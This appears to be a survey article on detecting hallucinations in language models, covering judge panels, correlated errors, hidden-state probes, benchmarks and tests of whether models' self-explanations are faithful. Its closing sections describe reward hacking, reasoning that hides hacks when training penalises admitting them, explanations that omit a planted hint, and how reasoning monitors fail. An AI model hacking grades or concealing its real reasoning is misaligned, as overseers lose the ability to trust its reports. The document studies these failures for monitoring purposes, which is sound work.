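The best small judges match GPT-6 Sol on document support at about a hundredth of the price. But the three judges with nearly equal scores in that column make very different errors. In the next table, the last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming first that 35% of answers are unsupported, as in the test, and then a more typical 5%.

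| Judge | Unsupported answers caught | Good answers flagged | Flags that are right (35% unsupported) | Flags that are right (5% unsupported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 64% | 15% |
| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 75% | 22% |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 92% | 53% |

GPT-6 Sol suits an operator who has people to check every flag, while Perplexity Decider suits one who wants to block answers automatically and can accept missing almost a third of the bad ones. Flagging only the answers GPT-6 Sol is most sure about would do little to make it less strict, because its stated confidence was at least 90% in 88% of verdicts across all the error types tested, and those verdicts included 69% of the wrong ones.

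Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. Reviewers found such errors when they checked DeepFact-Eval's disagreements on other benchmarks. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines this possibility by having two models judge summaries before people settle the result. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so their results may understate its ability, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Still, RAGTruth is an old benchmark for this field, and none of the judges tested came close to solving it.

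The judges did worse at detecting when a text contradicted itself. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.1% on this task and the best decision model 73.3%. jev missed 49% of the contradictions that researchers had inserted into documents and 81% of those in step-by-step reasoning. Detecting such errors requires no outside evidence, so one might expect judges to find them most easily.

Results from one subject area may not carry over to another. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on a mental health chatbot's replies. GPT judges caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations in the paper's own dataset and 1.6% in another. OpenAI's o3 found every omission, but only 18.6% of its omission flags were correct. One conventional detector flagged nothing and still reached 86% to 90% accuracy, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures reported without recall.

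### Two judges that miss the same errors

An obvious remedy for a judge that misses errors is to add another one. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of false answers, and the monitor flags an answer if either judge objects. If the misses are independent, both judges miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they are correlated, with $m$ the miss rate and $\rho$ the correlation, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

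If two judges each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both judges miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of errors. The second judge therefore catches 40% of the errors the first one misses, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

Correlation between the judges' mistakes reduces false alarms. If each judge also flags 10% of true answers, together they flag 19% when those mistakes are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Two similar judges therefore detect less confabulation than two different ones, but also raise fewer false alarms.

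Several studies have measured how strongly real judges' errors correlate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 entailment questions, using the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. The table applies the studies' average correlations to the example of two judges that each miss 20%.

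| Judges | Error correlation | False answers both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% |
| One frontier model and one small open model | 0.07 | 5% |
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 7% |
| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13% |

These correlations come from other tasks and include every kind of error, so the last column is only a rough guide to fact-checking. But they suggest that an example with a correlation of 0.5 is realistic for strong models.

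A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging the votes reduces random error, so it doesn't mean that two judges would be as accurate as the nine.

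Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On the harder questions, where at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. When all nine were wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the questions. A monitor with such judges would sometimes report that a source refutes a claim when the source merely doesn't confirm it.

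Part of this may reflect disputed labels. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. But even on those 179, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Disputed or wrong labels are a bigger problem for the highest figure in the table. Hossain and colleagues found that the three frontier judges were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs and made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. But when a benchmark's label is wrong, every judge that gets the question right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. Suppose three judges err independently on 5% of questions and 3% of the labels are wrong. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. For judges that err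 on 35% of questions, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation of only 0.01.

Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise and found little effect, but only on the weak open models. The 0.56 figure came from RewardBench 2, which Kohli had avoided because models supplied some of its labels, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude for factual questions. On a second dataset, about safe responses, the three judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, but the judges averaged only 71% accuracy and may have shared a view of safety that differed from the annotators'. The true correlation between frontier judges' errors is probably substantial but could be well below these figures.

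Correlations between judges are high even though models' repeated errors overlap little, with Llama consistently repeating fewer than a tenth of Qwen's. This is because two judges that err on the same yes-or-no question must give the same verdict, while two models that answer freely can be wrong in thousands of different ways. Since free answers can reveal disagreement even when both models are wrong, there is reason to ask a second model for its own answer before showing it the first model's.

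### Panels, cascades and quotations

Choosing judges from different developers only partly reduces their shared errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

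Majority voting among judge models has a mixed record. *SynthAVE*'s panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat each of its members. Kohli's panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one entailment set and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped. However, finding the best judge requires labelled examples, so a panel may be safer for an operator who has none.

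Hossain and colleagues tried mixing strong and weak judges, whose errors overlap least. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, while the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% on their own. Extra independent votes help little if many of them are wrong. The mixed panel did do better on the safety dataset, with 71.3% against 68.0%. They also tested two filters meant to discount shared errors, but neither beat plain majority voting on eight sets of human-labelled factual claims.

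A cascade makes better use of weak judges because it uses them selectively. Liu and colleagues tested one in which the strongest decision model judges every item first and sends those it is least confident about to the next model. In the best settings, the first model sent on 20% to 30% of items. The table compares the cascade's results with those of the strongest single decision model and GPT-6 Sol.

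| Type of error | Best decision model | Cascade | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Fabricated facts | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Unsupported by the document | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% |

The cascade cost 1% to 3% as much as GPT-6 Sol. Liu and colleagues chose the settings on the same items they tested, which inflates the scores, but choosing them on separate items lowered the scores by at most 0.5 points. Majority voting with the same three models raised scores by only about one point on the two truth tasks and lowered them on document support. A cascade can't fix errors that the first model makes with confidence, because those items never reach the second model.

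Another safeguard is to require quotations. The judges in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* had to give a reason and copy the exact words of the summary that they considered unsupported. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the summary, and a person can go straight to the disputed phrase. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that the quoted phrase is unsupported. A judge that gives a verdict of "supported" could similarly be asked to copy the supporting passage from the source.

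Asking for reasoning can also make judging worse. When Kohli had the judges reason step by step first, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and the correlation between errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Those models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently. Guidance from specialists looks more promising, at least in narrow fields. With it, the mental health study's own method scored 0.72 for hallucinations on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.17 for the GPT judges.

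### Preference for one's own output

A judge may also be lenient toward its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* measured this by having models rate summaries from one to five. If GPT-4 gives Claude 2's summary a 2 and its own summary of the same article a 3, Claude 2's normalized score is 2/(2+3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries.

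A model's preference for its own text isn't necessarily a bias, because that text may be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to earlier studies, which lacked direct experimental manipulation. Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models showed no less self-preference, and sometimes more.

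These results concern the quality of whole pieces of work. A judge that overrates its own essay won't necessarily accept a false date in it. But when the same model checks the essay for truth, it may also miss the error because it probably learned the same false date. Using a different model as judge avoids the self-preference and at least some of the shared errors.

Other biases also appear mainly in comparisons of whole responses. All nine of Kohli's judges favored whichever response came first on RewardBench, even though the prompt warned against it. Liu and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known faults of judge models. A confident tone might have a similar effect on a judge that is assessing truth but doesn't know the answer and has little other evidence. Splitting a text into single claims before judging them should reduce the influence of length, and rewriting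 each claim in plain words might reduce the influence of tone.

### Benchmarks labelled by judge models

Many benchmarks for testing detectors also get their labels from a judge model. If the judge and the detector make the same mistakes, the benchmark will count those mistakes as correct answers.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are false, and the labelling model misses 40 of them, so only 160 are labelled false. For simplicity, suppose also that neither the labelling model nor the judges flag any true answers as false. The table shows how four judges would score against these labels.

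| Judge under test | False answers it really catches | Recall against the labels | "False alarms" recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses nothing | 200 of 200 | 100% | 40 |
| Misses 40, independently of the labeller | 160 of 200 | 80% | 32 |
| Misses 40, with a correlation of 0.5 | 160 of 200 | 90% | 16 |
| Misses the same 40 as the labeller | 160 of 200 | 100% | 0 |

The judge that misses the same confabulations as the labeller gets a perfect score, while the judge that makes no errors appears to raise 40 false alarms. A detector can therefore rank higher on such a benchmark by becoming more like the labeller.

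Labelling models are usually given reference answers, which makes their task much easier than a monitor's. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each response with reference answers and mark it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. They excluded abstentions so that expressions of doubt wouldn't count as errors. Su and colleagues also gave their labelling model the evidence, and human reviewers disagreed with only 1% to 3% of its labels. Errors at that rate would hardly affect a comparison between detectors with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.80, but they make a lead of a point or two hard to interpret.

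The older alternative to a labelling model is to count how many words an answer shares with the reference. This method treats "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "The treaty was signed in 1849" as almost identical, so replacing the judge with a word count isn't an obvious improvement. *HalluGuard* (2026) scores detectors under both kinds of label, which at least shows which results depend on the choice of label.

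Models also write some of the errors in these benchmarks. For HADTest, one of the sets that Liu and colleagues used for truth judging, GPT-4o inserted a single factual error into each altered response, and two people validated it. All six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on HADTest's fabricated facts than on its contradictions of known facts. On FAVABench, where people marked errors that models had made on their own, the judges showed no consistent difference between the two types. Fabrications that a model inserts on request may be easier to spot than the accidental ones a monitor has to catch.

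## Direct comparisons with detectors that read internals

Tan and colleagues found that probes detect repeated errors much better than sampling checks do. It is less clear how much a monitor gains from internals in general. Most detectors that read internals are also trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the model's mistakes, while text-only detectors usually aren't. A comparison therefore has to separate the benefit of reading internals from the benefit of the labels.

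### How a probe works

Training a simple probe takes four steps.

1. A developer collects answers from the model and labels each one true or false, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
2. The developer runs each question and answer through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers per answer.
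3. A training program searches for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring $p$ close to 1 for the false answers and close to 0 for the true ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

4. For a new answer, the probe computes $p$ from the hidden states and uses it as the suspicion score.

Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced weights of (0.8, 0.3, −1) and a constant of −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, so $p$ is about 0.65. Many probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

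A probe adds very little computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues timed detectors on up to 100 questions with Llama 3.2 3B. Two of the probes took under 5 seconds, while sampling checks took around 440 seconds, mostly spent generating the extra answers.

A probe learns whatever separates the true answers from the false ones in its training set. If most of the false answers are about obscure people, it may learn to recognize obscure people and then flag true statements about them as false.

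Some methods use hidden states without labels. EigenScore has the model answer a question several times and averages the hidden states of each answer, so each answer becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Answers with different meanings tend to lie further apart. The score measures how spread out the points are:

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log_{10}\sigma_i$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the $r$ singular values of the points' covariance matrix, which describe the spread in different directions. OpenHalDet's version adds 0.001 to each to keep the logarithm finite. If the model gives the same answer in the same words every time, the hidden states are also the same, so every $\sigma_i$ is 0.001 and the score is −3, its lowest possible value. EigenScore is a sampling check that measures disagreement in hidden states instead of in text, and like the text-based checks, it misses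 errors that the model repeats across samples.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on hidden states to be logically consistent. The probe is trained to give two opposing versions of each answer probabilities that add up to 1, with one clearly higher than the other. It can separate true from false, but it can't show which side is true, so OpenHalDet uses labels to decide.

### Results from OpenHalDet

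OpenHalDet, published in June 2026, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The datasets cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and reading comprehension in several languages. Four models answered the questions, and every detector judged the same answers. Sampling-based detectors received five extra answers per question at temperature 1. Probes were trained on 60% of each dataset, and all detectors were tested on a separate 20%.

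The text-only group consisted of the model's stated confidence, two versions of SelfCheckGPT and a measure of how many words the sampled answers share. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all the datasets. It lists EigenScore, the only detector in the internals group that involved no training or fitting, separately from the best probe.

| Model | Text-only average | Internals average | Best text-only detector | EigenScore | Best probe |
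|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.651 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.623 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.757 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, text-only detectors averaged slightly higher than detectors that read internals. This is a weak argument for text-only monitoring, because several poor methods, such as CCS, which averaged 0.57 to 0.60, lower the internals average. An operator would use the best available method, and the best probe beat the best text-only detector by 0.06 to 0.13. Detectors that use token probabilities averaged 0.65 to 0.68.

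The gap also varies by task. The next table gives the best result in each group for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | EigenScore | Trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Answers based on supplied documents | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
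| Science | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Tool use | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Reading in several languages | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps imply that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, the sampling check would catch about 35% of false answers in question answering and the probe about 50%. In tool use, they would catch about 44% and 79%, respectively. No detector did well on summaries. The highest summary score for any of the four models was 0.70, from a text-only check on Llama 3.2 3B.

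The gap between probes and text-only detectors also varies widely across question sets, which an average doesn't show. On TriviaQA, the best sampling check for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, about the same as the best probe. On SQuAD v2, the best probe scored 0.90 and the best text-only detector 0.78. SQuAD v2 includes questions that the supplied passage can't answer, so a probe trained on it might gain much of its lead by recognizing those questions, without learning anything about false statements elsewhere.

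### Access or labels?

The four strongest internal detectors (SAPLMA, MIND, SEP and PRISM) were all trained on labelled errors. Li and colleagues list MIND as unsupervised and say that SEP learns to predict semantic entropy, but their appendix describes training both on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. The text-only detectors got no labels. EigenScore, which reads internals but also got no labels, did worse than the text-only average on three of the four models. Access to internals without labels therefore gave no clear advantage in this benchmark.

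Labels alone aren't enough either. The ICR Probe, which trains on labelled examples of how hidden states change from layer to layer, averaged only 0.59 to 0.61. The successful detectors used labels and also read the hidden states directly.

The timing runs used up to 100 answers per dataset, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing, so they suggest how much the probes depend on having enough labels. The table compares the AUROCs from those runs with those from the full data, averaged over the same four datasets.

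| Detector (Llama 3.2 3B) | Full data | Timing runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MIND probe | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| PRISM probe | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT with contradiction classifier | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Shared words between samples | 0.70 | 0.77 |

With so few test answers, these scores are very noisy. Less data should not improve the text-only detectors, so their higher scores are probably due to chance. Still, two of the three probes lost much of their accuracy, as expected when fitting thousands of parameters to 60 examples. An operator without labelled errors from its own field may do better with a sampling check than with a probe.

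OpenHalDet doesn't include a text-only detector trained on the same labels, which would be a fairer test. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, whose probes on a second model roughly matched or beat a probe on the answering model. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the labels rather than from access to the answering model.

The text-only group also leaves out the two methods that bring in outside knowledge, lookup and a separate judge model. It excludes self-grading too, where the answering model grades its own answer, because the benchmark scores the probability of the verdict and so counts the method as using token probabilities. On Qwen3 8B, self-grading averaged 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the best text-only detector. A monitor with text-only access could ask for the same grade and read the verdict, but it would lose the finer score that the probability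 provides.

The sampling checks may also be weaker than they could be. Semantic entropy averaged 0.58 to 0.62 in OpenHalDet, compared with 0.79 in the original study by Farquhar and colleagues. OpenHalDet used five samples instead of ten, and it compared meanings with a small classifier instead of GPT-3.5. Its tasks also include code and tool use, which the original study didn't cover.

The four main models are small (3 to 14 billion parameters), but a partial test on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results. The best probe beat the best text-only detector on all seven datasets tested, by 0.06 to 0.15. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, and a probe trained on them can also learn GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, which a sampling check cannot.

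### The direction of stated confidence

Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58 to 0.64 in OpenHalDet, which is weak but better than guessing, whereas Mason and Anand found AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, meaning that higher confidence went with errors. The two results may not conflict, because OpenHalDet chooses the direction of each score on the test set and reports no AUROC below 0.50. It would reverse a score with an AUROC of 0.36 and report 0.64. Its results therefore show how strongly confidence is related to error, but not in which direction.

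A real monitor has to choose the direction in advance, so the reported scores may overstate how useful stated confidence is.

Choosing the direction on the test set also raises the scores of detectors that only guess, especially on small datasets. For Llama 3.2 3B, the code set HumanEval had 33 test answers. If about 10 belong to the smaller class, a detector that guesses at random would score about 0.59 on average after the benchmark picks the better direction. Token probabilities scored 0.53 on that set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.77, so small differences between detectors in the code results mean little.

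### Hidden states and images

One way to avoid the problem of labels is to compare detectors that don't use them. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this for models that describe images in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). The models captioned 5,000 photographs, and the detectors had to pick out objects that the captions mentioned but the photographs didn't contain. Five detectors used hidden states or attention patterns. The two "black box" detectors used token probabilities, so the study compares internals with gray-box access and doesn't directly test text-only monitors.

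To find out where each invented object came from, Chen and colleagues gave the model its own caption again with a blank gray image. If the model still predicted the same object, they counted the error as language-driven. For example, a model might add a fork to a caption about a dinner table because the words often occur together. If the prediction changed, they counted the error as sensitive to the image, a group that probably includes objects the model misperceived.

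For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model the study analyzes most closely, every internal detector beat both token-probability detectors on language-driven errors, by 0.12 to 0.24 in area under the precision-recall curve. On image-sensitive errors, token probabilities matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. A plausible explanation is that when the model misreads the image, its hidden states contain the same mistake, so a detector that compares the caption with those states finds no mismatch.

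Much of the internal detectors' advantage on language-driven errors may come from word position, which anyone can see in the caption. Invented objects tend to appear late, after the model has described the obvious ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a detector that uses only how far into the caption a word appears. Averaged over six models, its AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.813 for the best internal detector and 0.719 for the better of the two token-probability detectors. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it beat all seven other detectors.

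They then tested whether the internal detectors relied on an object's position. They deleted the sentences before the object, which moved it closer to the start, and measured how far its suspicion score dropped. They also tried replacing those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but left the object in about the same position. The difference between the two drops is the effect of position alone. It accounted for 93% and 98% of the first drop for the two attention-based detectors, and for 67% and 20% for two detectors that compare hidden states for words and image regions.

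A detector that relies on an object's position in the description fails when the order of objects changes. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, the invented objects appeared earlier, and the two attention-based detectors did little better than guessing. A user who needs help finding small objects could reasonably ask for this.

Internals still added some information. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, combining word position with all five internal detectors gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66, compared with about 0.5 for position alone. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.71. This combination required training on labelled captions.

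### New languages and new questions

A probe learns from particular examples, so its accuracy may fall on unfamiliar text. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, July 2026) tested this with six models that handle both English and Arabic. It used 772 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, along with Arabic translations, to change the language while keeping the subject the same. The detector was a small neural network trained on features of hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

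The table shows AUROCs when the detector trained on the same language as the test, and when it trained on the other one.

| Model | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
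| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Alansari and colleagues write that testing a detector in a different language from the one it was trained on consistently makes detection worse. Phi-4-mini is an exception, since its detector did equally well on Arabic whether it was trained on Arabic or English. SILMA's detector did worse than guessing when switched in either direction. Aya's detector lost almost no performance going from English to Arabic but lost a lot going from Arabic to English. An operator therefore couldn't safely assume that a detector that works in one language will work in another, even for the same model and questions.

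The researchers also helped the detector by rescaling the features of each language separately, because Arabic text produces lower and more varied token probabilities than English. This requires a collection of answers in the new language, though not labels for them, so a monitor that has to judge the first Arabic answer it sees couldn't do it.

Changing the questions but not the language had mixed effects. For four of the six models, detectors trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA and tested on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions, beat detectors trained on HalluScore itself. For Aya, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's labels are clearer and so make better training data. When both the language and the questions changed, scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 for detectors trained on English TruthfulQA and tested on HalluScore, and from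 0.51 to 0.65 in the opposite direction.

The HalluScore results also show that measures other than AUROC can hide a poor detector. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 score of 0.98 but an AUROC of only 0.57. Most of the answers were false, so a detector that flags nearly everything gets high precision and recall. The same detector would be almost useless on a service where most answers are true.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

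The probes described so far mostly score a finished answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model produces it. They concentrated on names, dates, places and citations because a program can mark exactly where these begin and end. A claim such as "she resigned because of the fire" has no such boundaries, so a detector could score it only at the end of the sentence.

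The probe's training labels came from outside the model. Each model wrote long answers to thousands of factual questions, with an instruction to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two categories as hallucinations. A probe trained on these labels learns to imitate the web check, so it could flag a true detail that isn't recorded online.

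Marked phrases are also often longer than the errors they contain. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last token may be wrong. The probe first learned from every token in a phrase, and training then gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token. A false phrase then needed only one high-scoring token, while every token in a true phrase had to score low.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A second version of the probe, trained together with small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90. Those additions can change what the model writes, so the training included a penalty for changing it too much.

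Both scores measure agreement with the automatic labels, which contain many mistakes. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 20% of details are false, only about 56% of the "hallucination" labels are right. A person who checked 50 labels by searching the web agreed with 84% of them. The comparison with semantic entropy has the same imbalance as OpenHalDet, since only the probe was trained on labels.

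Some of the transfer results are better than those in *CrossHallu*. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions, though probes trained only on short answers did poorly on long ones. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on invented names and similar details. They may therefore respond to some general sign of unreliable text.

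A probe trained on one model could also detect invented details in text by other models. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' results for probes on a second model and extends them from short answers to long ones. Obeso and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they also don't show how well this would work on text from a much stronger commercial model.

### Monitors in production

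Developers can read the internals of their own models, and at least one already does so in deployment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team at Anthropic now prioritizes safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that monitoring outputs and written reasoning will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

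That concern is mainly about misconduct, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It matters less for an ordinary false date, because a monitor can look up the correct one whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

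## Tests of what models say about their own processing

A monitor can catch a wrong date in a model's answer by looking up the correct one, without knowing how the model made the error. It can't check a model's account of how it reached an answer this way, because no public document records the computation.

In one example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the model's internal computation, they found one process that estimated the sum as near 92 and another that worked out only the last digit, using a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two results combined to give 95, and the researchers found no sign of a carried 1.

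According to the researchers, a model learns to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text but learns to add through a separate process, so its description may not match how it adds.

None of the usual outside checks would catch a model that wrongly says it added two numbers by the method taught in school. Repeated sampling would probably produce the same explanation every time, because most people explain addition that way. A search would confirm that the method exists and works. A judge model would rate every step valid and the answer right.

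### Planted hints

Researchers can test some processing claims without reading internals, by planting a hint and checking whether the model admits to using it.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models that write out their reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reused four of that paper's hints on Qwen2.5 7B, which had to answer with a single letter. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a wrong option when a hint pointed to it. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge. Each column is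 based on 100 questions.

| Hint | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favors the option | +15 | +25 |
| Data attached to the question list the option as the answer | +35 | +33 |
| Grading code, marked as hidden from the model, accepts only that option | +27 | +22 |
| A message gives the answer and tells the model it has gained unauthorized access to the system | +18 | +18 |

All four hints clearly influenced the model. The figures measure how often this happened, but not how often a model leaves such a hint out of its explanation, because this model gave no explanations.

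An explanation that leaves out the hint isn't always a confabulation. Suppose a model writes "D, because the treaty came before the war", when it chose D because of the hint. The treaty may well have come first, but that isn't why the model chose D, so the explanation is false. If the model only lists some facts about the treaty, it has omitted the cause without stating anything untrue. A count of explanations that don't mention the hint includes both cases.

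The researchers who studied addition also traced how a hint affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't compute that cosine on its own. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written reasoning then gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. Internally, the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a value that would produce it.

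An outside monitor could have discovered much of this by changing the user's suggested answer, which requires only text access. When the researchers did this, the model's written working changed to arrive at the new answer. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the same answer whatever the user suggested. The suggestion therefore determined the result in the first problem but not in the second.

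### What happens when training penalizes admissions

Written reasoning is often informative despite these failures. *CoT Monitoring* tested whether one model could detect when another, OpenAI's o3-mini, was "reward hacking" on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Monitoring o3-mini's written reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, and the weaker GPT-4o was good enough to serve as the monitor.

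Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing, and a penalty in training can change that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

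If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, which is still most of the total. The use of hacking vocabulary also fell much more than mentions of hacks did, so a monitor that searched for telltale words would probably have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that read for meaning.

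Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. This suggests the penalty caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Google could count the unmentioned hacks because they left signs in the solutions. A monitor that reads a program can look for the same signs, such as code that returns the expected test results without computing them. A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question contains no such signs, so the monitor has to run the model again.

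### What reruns and logs can settle

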